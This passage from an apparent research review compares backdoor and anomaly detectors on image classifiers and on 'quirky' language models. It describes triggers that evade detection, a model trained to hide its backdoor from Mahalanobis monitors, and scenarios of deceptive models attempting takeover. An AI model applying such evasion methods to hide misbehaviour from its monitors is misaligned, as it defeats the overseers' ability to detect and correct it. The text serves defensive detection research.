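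The DER can't show whether the backdoor was active on those missed images. An AUROC computed only on triggered images that received the attacker's label would show this. If that AUROC stayed near 1 at a rate of 0.1%, the detectors would be reliably flagging images on which the backdoor was active, and the low DER would mostly reflect triggers that failed to activate the backdoor.

A lower poisoning rate doesn't make every defence worse. In *BackdoorBench*, retraining a network on a small set of clean images worked worst at intermediate rates. The attack success rate after retraining rose with the poisoning rate at first, then fell sharply. The suggested reason is that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so retraining changes its weights more. For the attack that patches images without changing their labels, the network's accuracy on the retraining images was 99% at a 5%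 poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. This explanation doesn't apply to detectors that leave the weights unchanged.

A patch trigger may be harder to detect at poisoning rates lower than those most papers test. FLARE caught nearly all poisoned images at every rate from 2% to 10%, but Hou and colleagues tested only rates at which the attack success rate exceeded 80%. Li and colleagues' BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 still worked almost every time at 1%, which is below that range.

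### The number of classes

With an all-to-one BadNets patch and a 10% poisoning rate, Activation Clustering caught 99.54% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 training images each. Poisoning a tenth of the 100,000 images moves 10,000 of them into a class that has at most 500 clean ones, so about 95% of that class is poisoned. Activation Clustering takes the smaller cluster to be the poisoned one, so it fails here as it did in Tamang's tests with half a class poisoned. The patch itself had not become hard to detect, since IBD-PSC, which doesn't compare cluster sizes, still caught 98% and flagged only 0.75% of clean images.

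A detector that has a trusted set can also do worse when there are more classes. The table gives Keenan and colleagues' DERs for TrojanNN, their only small patch, at a 5% poisoning rate. The number of trusted pictures per class is calculated from the size of each trusted set.

| | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Trusted pictures per class, on average | 73 | 250 | 25 | 12.5 |
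| STRIP | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Class-wise score, correlation | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.906 |
| Class-wise score, concordance | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.965 | 0.981 |

The class-wise score compares a new picture with each class and keeps the best match. With more classes and fewer pictures in each, a triggered picture is more likely to match one of them by chance. Suppose its correlations with individual trusted pictures are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten classes of 250 pictures each, the highest class average would be about 0.03. With 200 classes of 12.5 pictures each, it would be about 0.23, which might be mistaken for a real match.

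That can't be the whole explanation, because the concordance version also keeps the best class and still scored 0.981 on Tiny ImageNet. It is sensitive to the level and spread of the losses, which probably rules out many chance matches. STRIP, which doesn't compare the picture with separate classes, shows no decline.

### The architecture

Hou and colleagues repeated some of their tests with VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, two other convolutional networks. FLARE again caught every poisoned image under both label rules. Its only false alarms came with VGG-19 when triggered images received random wrong labels, where it flagged 9.9% of clean images.

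Switching to a vision transformer is a larger change, and there is little evidence on how well detectors work there. Keenan and colleagues tested only one type of image classifier, a version of ResNet-18. FLARE scales its values with statistics from batch normalization, which vision transformers normally lack, so it would need another way to scale them. Designers would also have to choose which tokens a detector reads. In Karayalçin and colleagues' transformers, information about a patch took two or three layers to reach the class token in a form that affected the answer, so a detector that read only this token in the first layers might miss the trigger. Their BadNets triggers also worked poorly on CIFAR-100, and a low detection score on such a network could be due to the weak attack as much as to the detector.

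### The size of the patch

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tests how well the attack works on four convolutional networks with different trigger sizes, positions and colours, and different poisoning rates. For detectors, most of the evidence on trigger size comes from comparisons that also change something else.

Zhou and colleagues tested three patches against STRIP and Februus, a defence that removes the most influential region of a picture and paints over the gap. The smallest patch was a yellow 2 × 2 pixel block on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, or 0.4% of the picture. The next was a round British flag covering about 5% of a photograph of a face. The last was a larger square, optimized to excite chosen neurons.

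| | Yellow block | British flag | Optimized square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet20 | MobileNet | VGG16 |
| Attack success rate after STRIP | 55.0% | 15.6% | 0.2% |
| Attack success rate after Februus | 0.5% | 3.5% | 92.8% |
| Clean accuracy before and after STRIP | 99.97%, 77.7% | 93.3%, 89.1% | 95.5%, 95.5% |

STRIP does worst on the smallest patch and Februus on the largest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the blending in STRIP, which can damage a delicate trigger, and the heatmap in Februus, which may cover only part of a large trigger and leave enough of it to work. Both explanations are plausible, but the columns differ in more than patch size. Each has its own network, and the signs differ from the faces in resolution as well as content. STRIP also did far worse on the yellow block than in Gao and colleagues' own test on the same traffic signs, where it missed none of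 the pictures with a small trigger. Details such as the threshold and the blending strength may therefore matter as much as patch size.

A cleaner comparison keeps the network and the flag the same and changes only the number of copies. Adding copies made the trigger easier for STRIP to catch but harder for Februus. The attack success rate after STRIP fell from 15.6% with one flag to 0.9% with two and 0.3% with three. More copies make it more likely that part of the trigger survives blending. After Februus, the rate rose from 3.5% to 28.5% and 50.9%, because the heatmap often missed one of the flags.

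### Local and image-wide triggers

Keenan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between kinds of trigger. They tested the same detectors against seven attacks on the same type of network. The table shows the resulting DERs on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Attack | Change to the picture | STRIP | Class-wise score | Offline method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | small patch, optimized to excite chosen neurons | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
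| SSBA | faint pattern, different for each picture | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.965 |
| SIG | faint waves | 0.899 | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| LF | faint, smooth pattern | 0.795 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| Blended | another picture, blended in | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| BPP | slightly coarser colours | 0.564 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.500 | 0.913 | 0.907 |

STRIP and the class-wise score differ by only 0.019 on the patch trigger. On the six image-wide triggers, STRIP averages 0.75 and the class-wise score averages 0.96, and STRIP gives no protection against warped images.

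An image-wide trigger isn't always harder to detect, though. STRIP detects SSBA almost as well as it detects the patch, and better than the class-wise score does. The attacks also differ in more than how much of the image the trigger covers. For instance, the WaNet attacker controls the training as well as the data, while the Blended attacker only supplies poisoned images.

TrojanNN has to substitute for BadNets here because Keenan and colleagues left BadNets out. *BackdoorBench* classifies both triggers as visible and local, and both use the same pattern in every picture. A BadNets pattern is arbitrary, but the TrojanNN pattern is chosen for its effect on the network's neurons, which might make it easier to detect. Hou and colleagues tested both under the all-to-one rule. On CIFAR-10 the results were nearly identical. Activation Clustering caught 99.5% of the BadNets images and 99.6% of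 the TrojanNN ones, and SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC caught all of both. On Tiny ImageNet, TrojanNN was harder for two detectors. SCALE-UP caught 94.6% of the BadNets images but 82.8% of the TrojanNN ones, and IBD-PSC caught 98.0% and 82.7%. TrojanNN is therefore a fair substitute for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but a less certain one on datasets with many classes.

In the same tests, a visible patch with a complicated label rule was much harder for IBD-PSC to detect than an almost invisible warp with a simple one. The detector caught 99.98% of warped CIFAR-10 pictures under the all-to-one rule, but only 7.6% of pictures with a plain BadNets patch under the all-to-all rule.

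## Do detectors that succeed on patches succeed on harder anomalies?

A corner patch is visible, never changes and has nothing to do with the rest of the picture. Researchers have also tried similar detectors on language models, where the anomaly is a faulty way of answering an ordinary question or depends on something the model has to infer from the prompt. The detectors score close to 1 on some of these tasks and no better than chance on others.

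### Quirky language models

EleutherAI's experiments use "quirky" language models, which answer accurately for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, the model reads a name and a statement such as 12 + 14 = 26, then answers "True" or "False". For this statement, it answers "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob, whose rule adds one to the first digit of every sum and so gives 36. Other statements can get "False" for Alice or "True" for Bob, so a single answer doesn't reveal which rule the model used.

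Johnston and colleagues used twelve datasets of this kind, adapted from datasets Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five cover arithmetic, and the rest cover subjects such as city populations and science questions. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on each dataset. "Alice" and "Bob" each stood for a set of 16 names.

The trusted set contained only Alice prompts on the easiest quarter of questions, while the test set contained both Alice and Bob prompts on the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's answers only on easy questions. It also makes the task harder than a patch benchmark, where trusted and clean test images usually come from the same source. A detector that responds to any change will flag Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's.

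Johnston and colleagues combined several kinds of features with several scoring rules. Besides the Mahalanobis distance and the effects of attention heads, they tried these:

- The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space around a new activation vector is with how crowded it is around the nearest trusted vectors.
- The probe method fits a simple classifier that predicts the model's answers from activations on trusted prompts. It then estimates how much changes in earlier layers could reduce that classifier's accuracy.
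- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. One score counts the features that are active on a new prompt but were never active on a trusted one.
- Quantum entropy, an offline method, rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and finds the direction in which they still vary most. It combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance, much like Tran and colleagues' method with a trusted set added.

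The table gives AUROCs for an online and an offline detector, both using activations from all the layers they examined.

| Questions | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
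| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

On arithmetic, these detectors do about as well as on patches. On other tasks, the online detector is unreliable on Mistral and close to chance on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector they tried works across all models and tasks. The best online average was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, while quantum entropy averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

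Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the last three datasets in the table, so there was little to detect, and low scores there are not evidence against the detectors. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the published averages for Llama can be reproduced only by including these three datasets. Without them, the average for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations rises from 0.741 to 0.857. The Mahalanobis distance still did poorly on city populations (0.491) and sentiment (0.541), even though Llama did learn Bob's rule for both.

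The detectors' scores of 0.999 and 1.000 for Mistral on modular addition are also suspicious, because Mistral barely learned to distinguish the characters on that task. If the model answers Alice and Bob prompts in nearly the same way, a detector of unusual processing should find little. These detectors may have been responding to the names, much as an image detector may respond to an unfamiliar patch.

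The answers also changed between the trusted and test prompts in two datasets. For science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, and the answers to the Alice prompts about city populations switched completely. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but they kept both datasets to see how it would affect the detectors. Detection scores for Mistral were still near-perfect on the population dataset, so such a shift doesn't always prevent detection.

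Most of the detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so trying more of them helped less than their variety suggests. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, 0.99 with that of the count of new features, and 0.60 with that of a detector based on attribution. The count of new features should be almost ideal for detecting a patch, which activates neurons that clean images never use. On Llama, it averaged 0.737, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama's sentiment task, the local outlier factor scored 0.741 with the probe method's features and 0.488 with activations.

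### Why did Llama do worse than Mistral?

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held out Llama as a check. In a second research update, it examined why the detectors did so much worse on Llama for tasks other than arithmetic.

One possible reason is that Llama followed Bob's rule less strongly. It was less confident than Mistral, and on Bob prompts it leaned towards the true answer. To measure this, EleutherAI took the loss on each character's prompts using the other character's labels and subtracted the loss using the character's own labels. The smaller of the two differences is the quirkiness coefficient. Suppose the loss on Alice prompts is 0.4 for Alice's labels and 1.2 for Bob's, while the loss on Bob prompts is 0.9 for Bob's labels and 1.0 for Alice's. The differences are 0.8 and 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.1, which means the model has hardly learned Bob's rule. A negative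 coefficient means at least one character doesn't behave as intended.

Johnston and colleagues used a similar measure that averages the differences, and found a correlation of 0.745 between quirkiness and AUROC on Llama, but only 0.150 on Mistral. Weak behaviour can't be the whole explanation even for Llama, since it was strongly quirky on the sentiment task. EleutherAI had already chosen the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so longer training would probably not have strengthened the quirk without doing other damage.

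EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could evidently develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. It gave the work lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea. Johnston and colleagues note that Llama is the more capable model, but they studied only two models and leave open whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

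### How far apart are the two groups?

The distance between Alice and Bob prompts in activation space explained the scores better than quirkiness did. EleutherAI measured it at each layer with a separation statistic:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations (centroids) for Alice and Bob test prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the total variance. If the centroids are 2 apart and the total variance is 40, S is 2²/40 = 0.1.

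The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance stays near chance when S is small, rises steeply as S increases, and levels off near 1. Johnston and colleagues found no detector with a high score where S was below 0.01, and few with a low score where S was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, so more of its results fell in the range where AUROC is low.

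The earlier example of a layer with 512 activations gives a curve of the same shape. If half the test inputs have activations shifted by a distance s, the total variance is 512 + s²/4, and S is s²/(512 + s²/4).

| Length of shift s | Separation S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.33 | 1.000 |

The close match with the values of 0.01 and 0.1 is partly luck, because the curve's position depends on the number of activations and how they vary.

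Patch triggers probably belong on the flat top of this curve. This extrapolates from language models to images, since EleutherAI didn't measure S in an image classifier. The best evidence is that plain Euclidean distance did almost as well as Mahalanobis distance in Xian and colleagues' tests on BadNets. This suggests that the patch moves the activations far relative to their ordinary variation.

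At the flat top of the curve, a detector that registers only half the shift can score the same as one that registers all of it. Detectors' scores therefore differ mainly on the steep part, where several of the quirky tasks seem to lie.

An anomaly with a low S can still be detectable, because S divides by the total variance across all directions. Suppose the total variance is 100 but the anomaly causes a shift of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1. S is then about 0.01, but the shift is ten standard deviations long, so the Mahalanobis distance would easily detect it. Something similar may explain why three layers of Mistral had a relatively high AUROC despite little separation. It may also explain why Xian and colleagues' detector found WaNet's warped images far more reliably than Euclidean distance did.

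A defender can't calculate S, because that requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, but the total variance of the output scores accounted for only 21% of the variation in S, and the separation between Alice and Bob prompts in the outputs accounted for 9%. A defender therefore can't reliably infer how far a model's activations move by looking at how clearly its answers change.

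### A trigger that the model has to infer

Keenan and colleagues compared a fixed trigger with one that has no fixed wording. The fixed trigger was the tag described earlier, which made Gemma 2 2B give a hostile reply. In the harder version, each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. The model gave the same hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer, and a helpful one otherwise, so it had to infer the user's job from the text. Normal prompts also contain biographies, so the format doesn't distinguish them from triggered prompts.

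A third version used the tag again, but the model was trained to hide it. The training loss included a penalty for every triggered prompt that a set of Mahalanobis detectors flagged as anomalous. The table gives AUROCs for the finished models. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

| | Fixed tag | Biography | Fixed tag, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
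| Mahalanobis distance, normalized activations | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

With the fixed tag, all five detectors do well and perform similarly. With the biography, the Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance. The model had learned this backdoor well, giving the hostile reply to 97% of the triggered prompts and a normal reply to 98% of the others. The activations must contain the relevant information, because the model computes its reply from them. But biographies and requests vary in many other ways, and that variation probably obscures the difference that matters. This would make the separation statistic S small, although Keenan and colleagues didn't measure it.

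Keenan and colleagues' own method scored an impressive 0.982, but the result needs some caution. For language models, the method tracks the loss on the words of the model's reply, and the hostile reply is always the same short phrase. They scored only prompts on which the model had behaved as trained, so a program that searched the replies for that phrase would have an AUROC of 1 in all three tests. Their method doesn't search for the phrase, but some of its advantage may come from how unusual the reply is rather than from how the model arrived at it.

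Their test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob prompts both lead to "True" or "False". The offline version of their method had an AUROC of 1.0. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so the test left out the easy-to-hard shift that Johnston and colleagues had included. The Mahalanobis distance had also already reached 1.000 on addition with that shift, so addition can't show which detector is better. The non-arithmetic datasets on which Llama had learned Bob's rule would allow a more useful comparison.

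The results for the hidden tag have a similar limit. A model trained to evade Mahalanobis detectors also evaded some other detectors that read activations, but it didn't evade Keenan and colleagues' method, which nobody had trained it to evade. Their method is also slow on language models, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read Gemma's activations.

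### Is a backdoor a good stand-in for deliberate misbehaviour?

Researchers put even the biography trigger into a model on purpose. Alignment researchers are mainly interested in models that might misbehave without anyone planning it, and they disagree about how much backdoors can teach them about such models.

The case for testing detectors on backdoors is that they have a similar structure to harder anomalies. Jenner and colleagues compare a backdoor with a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it can successfully take over. Both are very rare or absent in normal use, and the aim with both is to avoid even one failure. Ordinary tests don't help much with either, because they measure average behaviour. Jacob Hilton of ARC made the same point about current training methods in a talk in October 2024.

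In ARC's analogy, the backdoored model corresponds to a deceptively aligned model, and the original model corresponds to a reliably aligned one. The trigger is any clue that the model is no longer in training, and the attacker is the training process itself. ARC acknowledges that treating training as an attacker is difficult, because an attacker without limits always wins, while any particular limit may be unrealistic.

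Jenner and colleagues object to their own comparison between poisoning attacks and scheming models. In a poisoning attack, the training data explicitly teach the model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave for the first time without such training. This affects which defences make sense. Retraining a backdoored model on trusted data often weakens the backdoor, but it would do nothing about a treacherous turn, because the trusted data would only be more of the normal training data.

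The objection may matter even more for detectors. A patch probably shifts the activations so far because training on poisoned images has strengthened the link between the patch and the attacker's label. A model that had never misbehaved during training would have no such link, and it might plan a harmful action with much the same internal mechanisms it uses for a harmless one.

There is still reason to expect some anomaly. Jenner and colleagues argue that an attempted takeover would depend on the model's belief that it can now succeed, and that this belief never helped explain its behaviour in training. Even if they are right, it is unclear how much that belief would change the activations. The belief resembles the biography trigger more than a patch, because the model would have to infer it from many details of its situation.

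ARC's theoretical results also depend on where the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models holds. In its game, a defender can win by training new models on small samples, because the trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and new models trained in the same way might also be deceptive. ARC concludes that this defence seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

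In other respects, the analogy may be too pessimistic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic constructions that make a backdoor undetectable in theory, though ARC thinks training could hide a mechanism in a looser sense. The defender can also observe the whole training process, which would be like seeing some of the attacker's secrets.

A similar dispute followed *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that survived standard safety training. One co-author argued in an online discussion that these models are a closer analogy than ordinary backdoors because they reason in a way consistent with deceptive alignment. A commenter replied that malicious data could easily plant a backdoor, but that it is harder to argue one would arise naturally. Keenan and colleagues based their fixed tag on this work, but their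 test measures only whether a detector flags the trigger, not whether the model reasons deceptively.

### Tests that get harder step by step

Jenner and colleagues propose a series of increasingly difficult benchmarks. They want to know which features of a task make it hard, such as whether the detector can use untrusted inputs and how much normal inputs differ from trusted ones. Their suggestions remove different advantages that a patch gives the detector.

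| Proposed test | What makes it harder or more realistic than a patch |
|---|---|
| Measurement tampering | The model makes measurements look good when the facts are not, with no fixed marker in the input |
| Telling natural mechanisms apart | Both mechanisms already exist in the pretrained model, and nobody planted either |
| Adversarial inputs, or misleading correlations that stop holding | Nobody trained the model on examples of the failure |
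| Attacks on the detector | Someone changes the model or the input specifically to avoid an alarm |
| Training against the detector | The model may learn to avoid alarms instead of behaving well |

Roger and colleagues (2023) have already built a benchmark for measurement tampering. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the benchmark contains generated stories with questions about them, and each question has a true answer and a measurement that can be wrong. The trusted set contains only cases in which the measurement matches the truth, and the detector has to find false measurements elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues would like more tasks at the difficult end of this benchmark, but only if there are strong reasons to think the tasks can be solved. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the detector is bad or that the task is impossible.

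ARC suggests similar changes to its theoretical game. The attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The game could also limit the attacker's computing time, require the original function to come from training on a dataset, or let the defender see a record of the attacker's computation. The last change would represent a developer who can watch the training process.

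Jenner and colleagues also warn that researchers may design detectors that do well on imperfect benchmarks without getting better at the real problem. Any test with known answers may be a poor substitute for realistic cases, and it may be hard to tell whether it is. They suggest using many benchmarks, each of which isolates one difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Making the tests harder than reality would add a margin of safety.

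EleutherAI's results on a held-out model show how useful such a check can be. Quantum entropy was its best method on Mistral, with a perfect AUROC on questions about city populations. On Llama, which had also learned Bob's rule for these questions, the same method scored 0.538.
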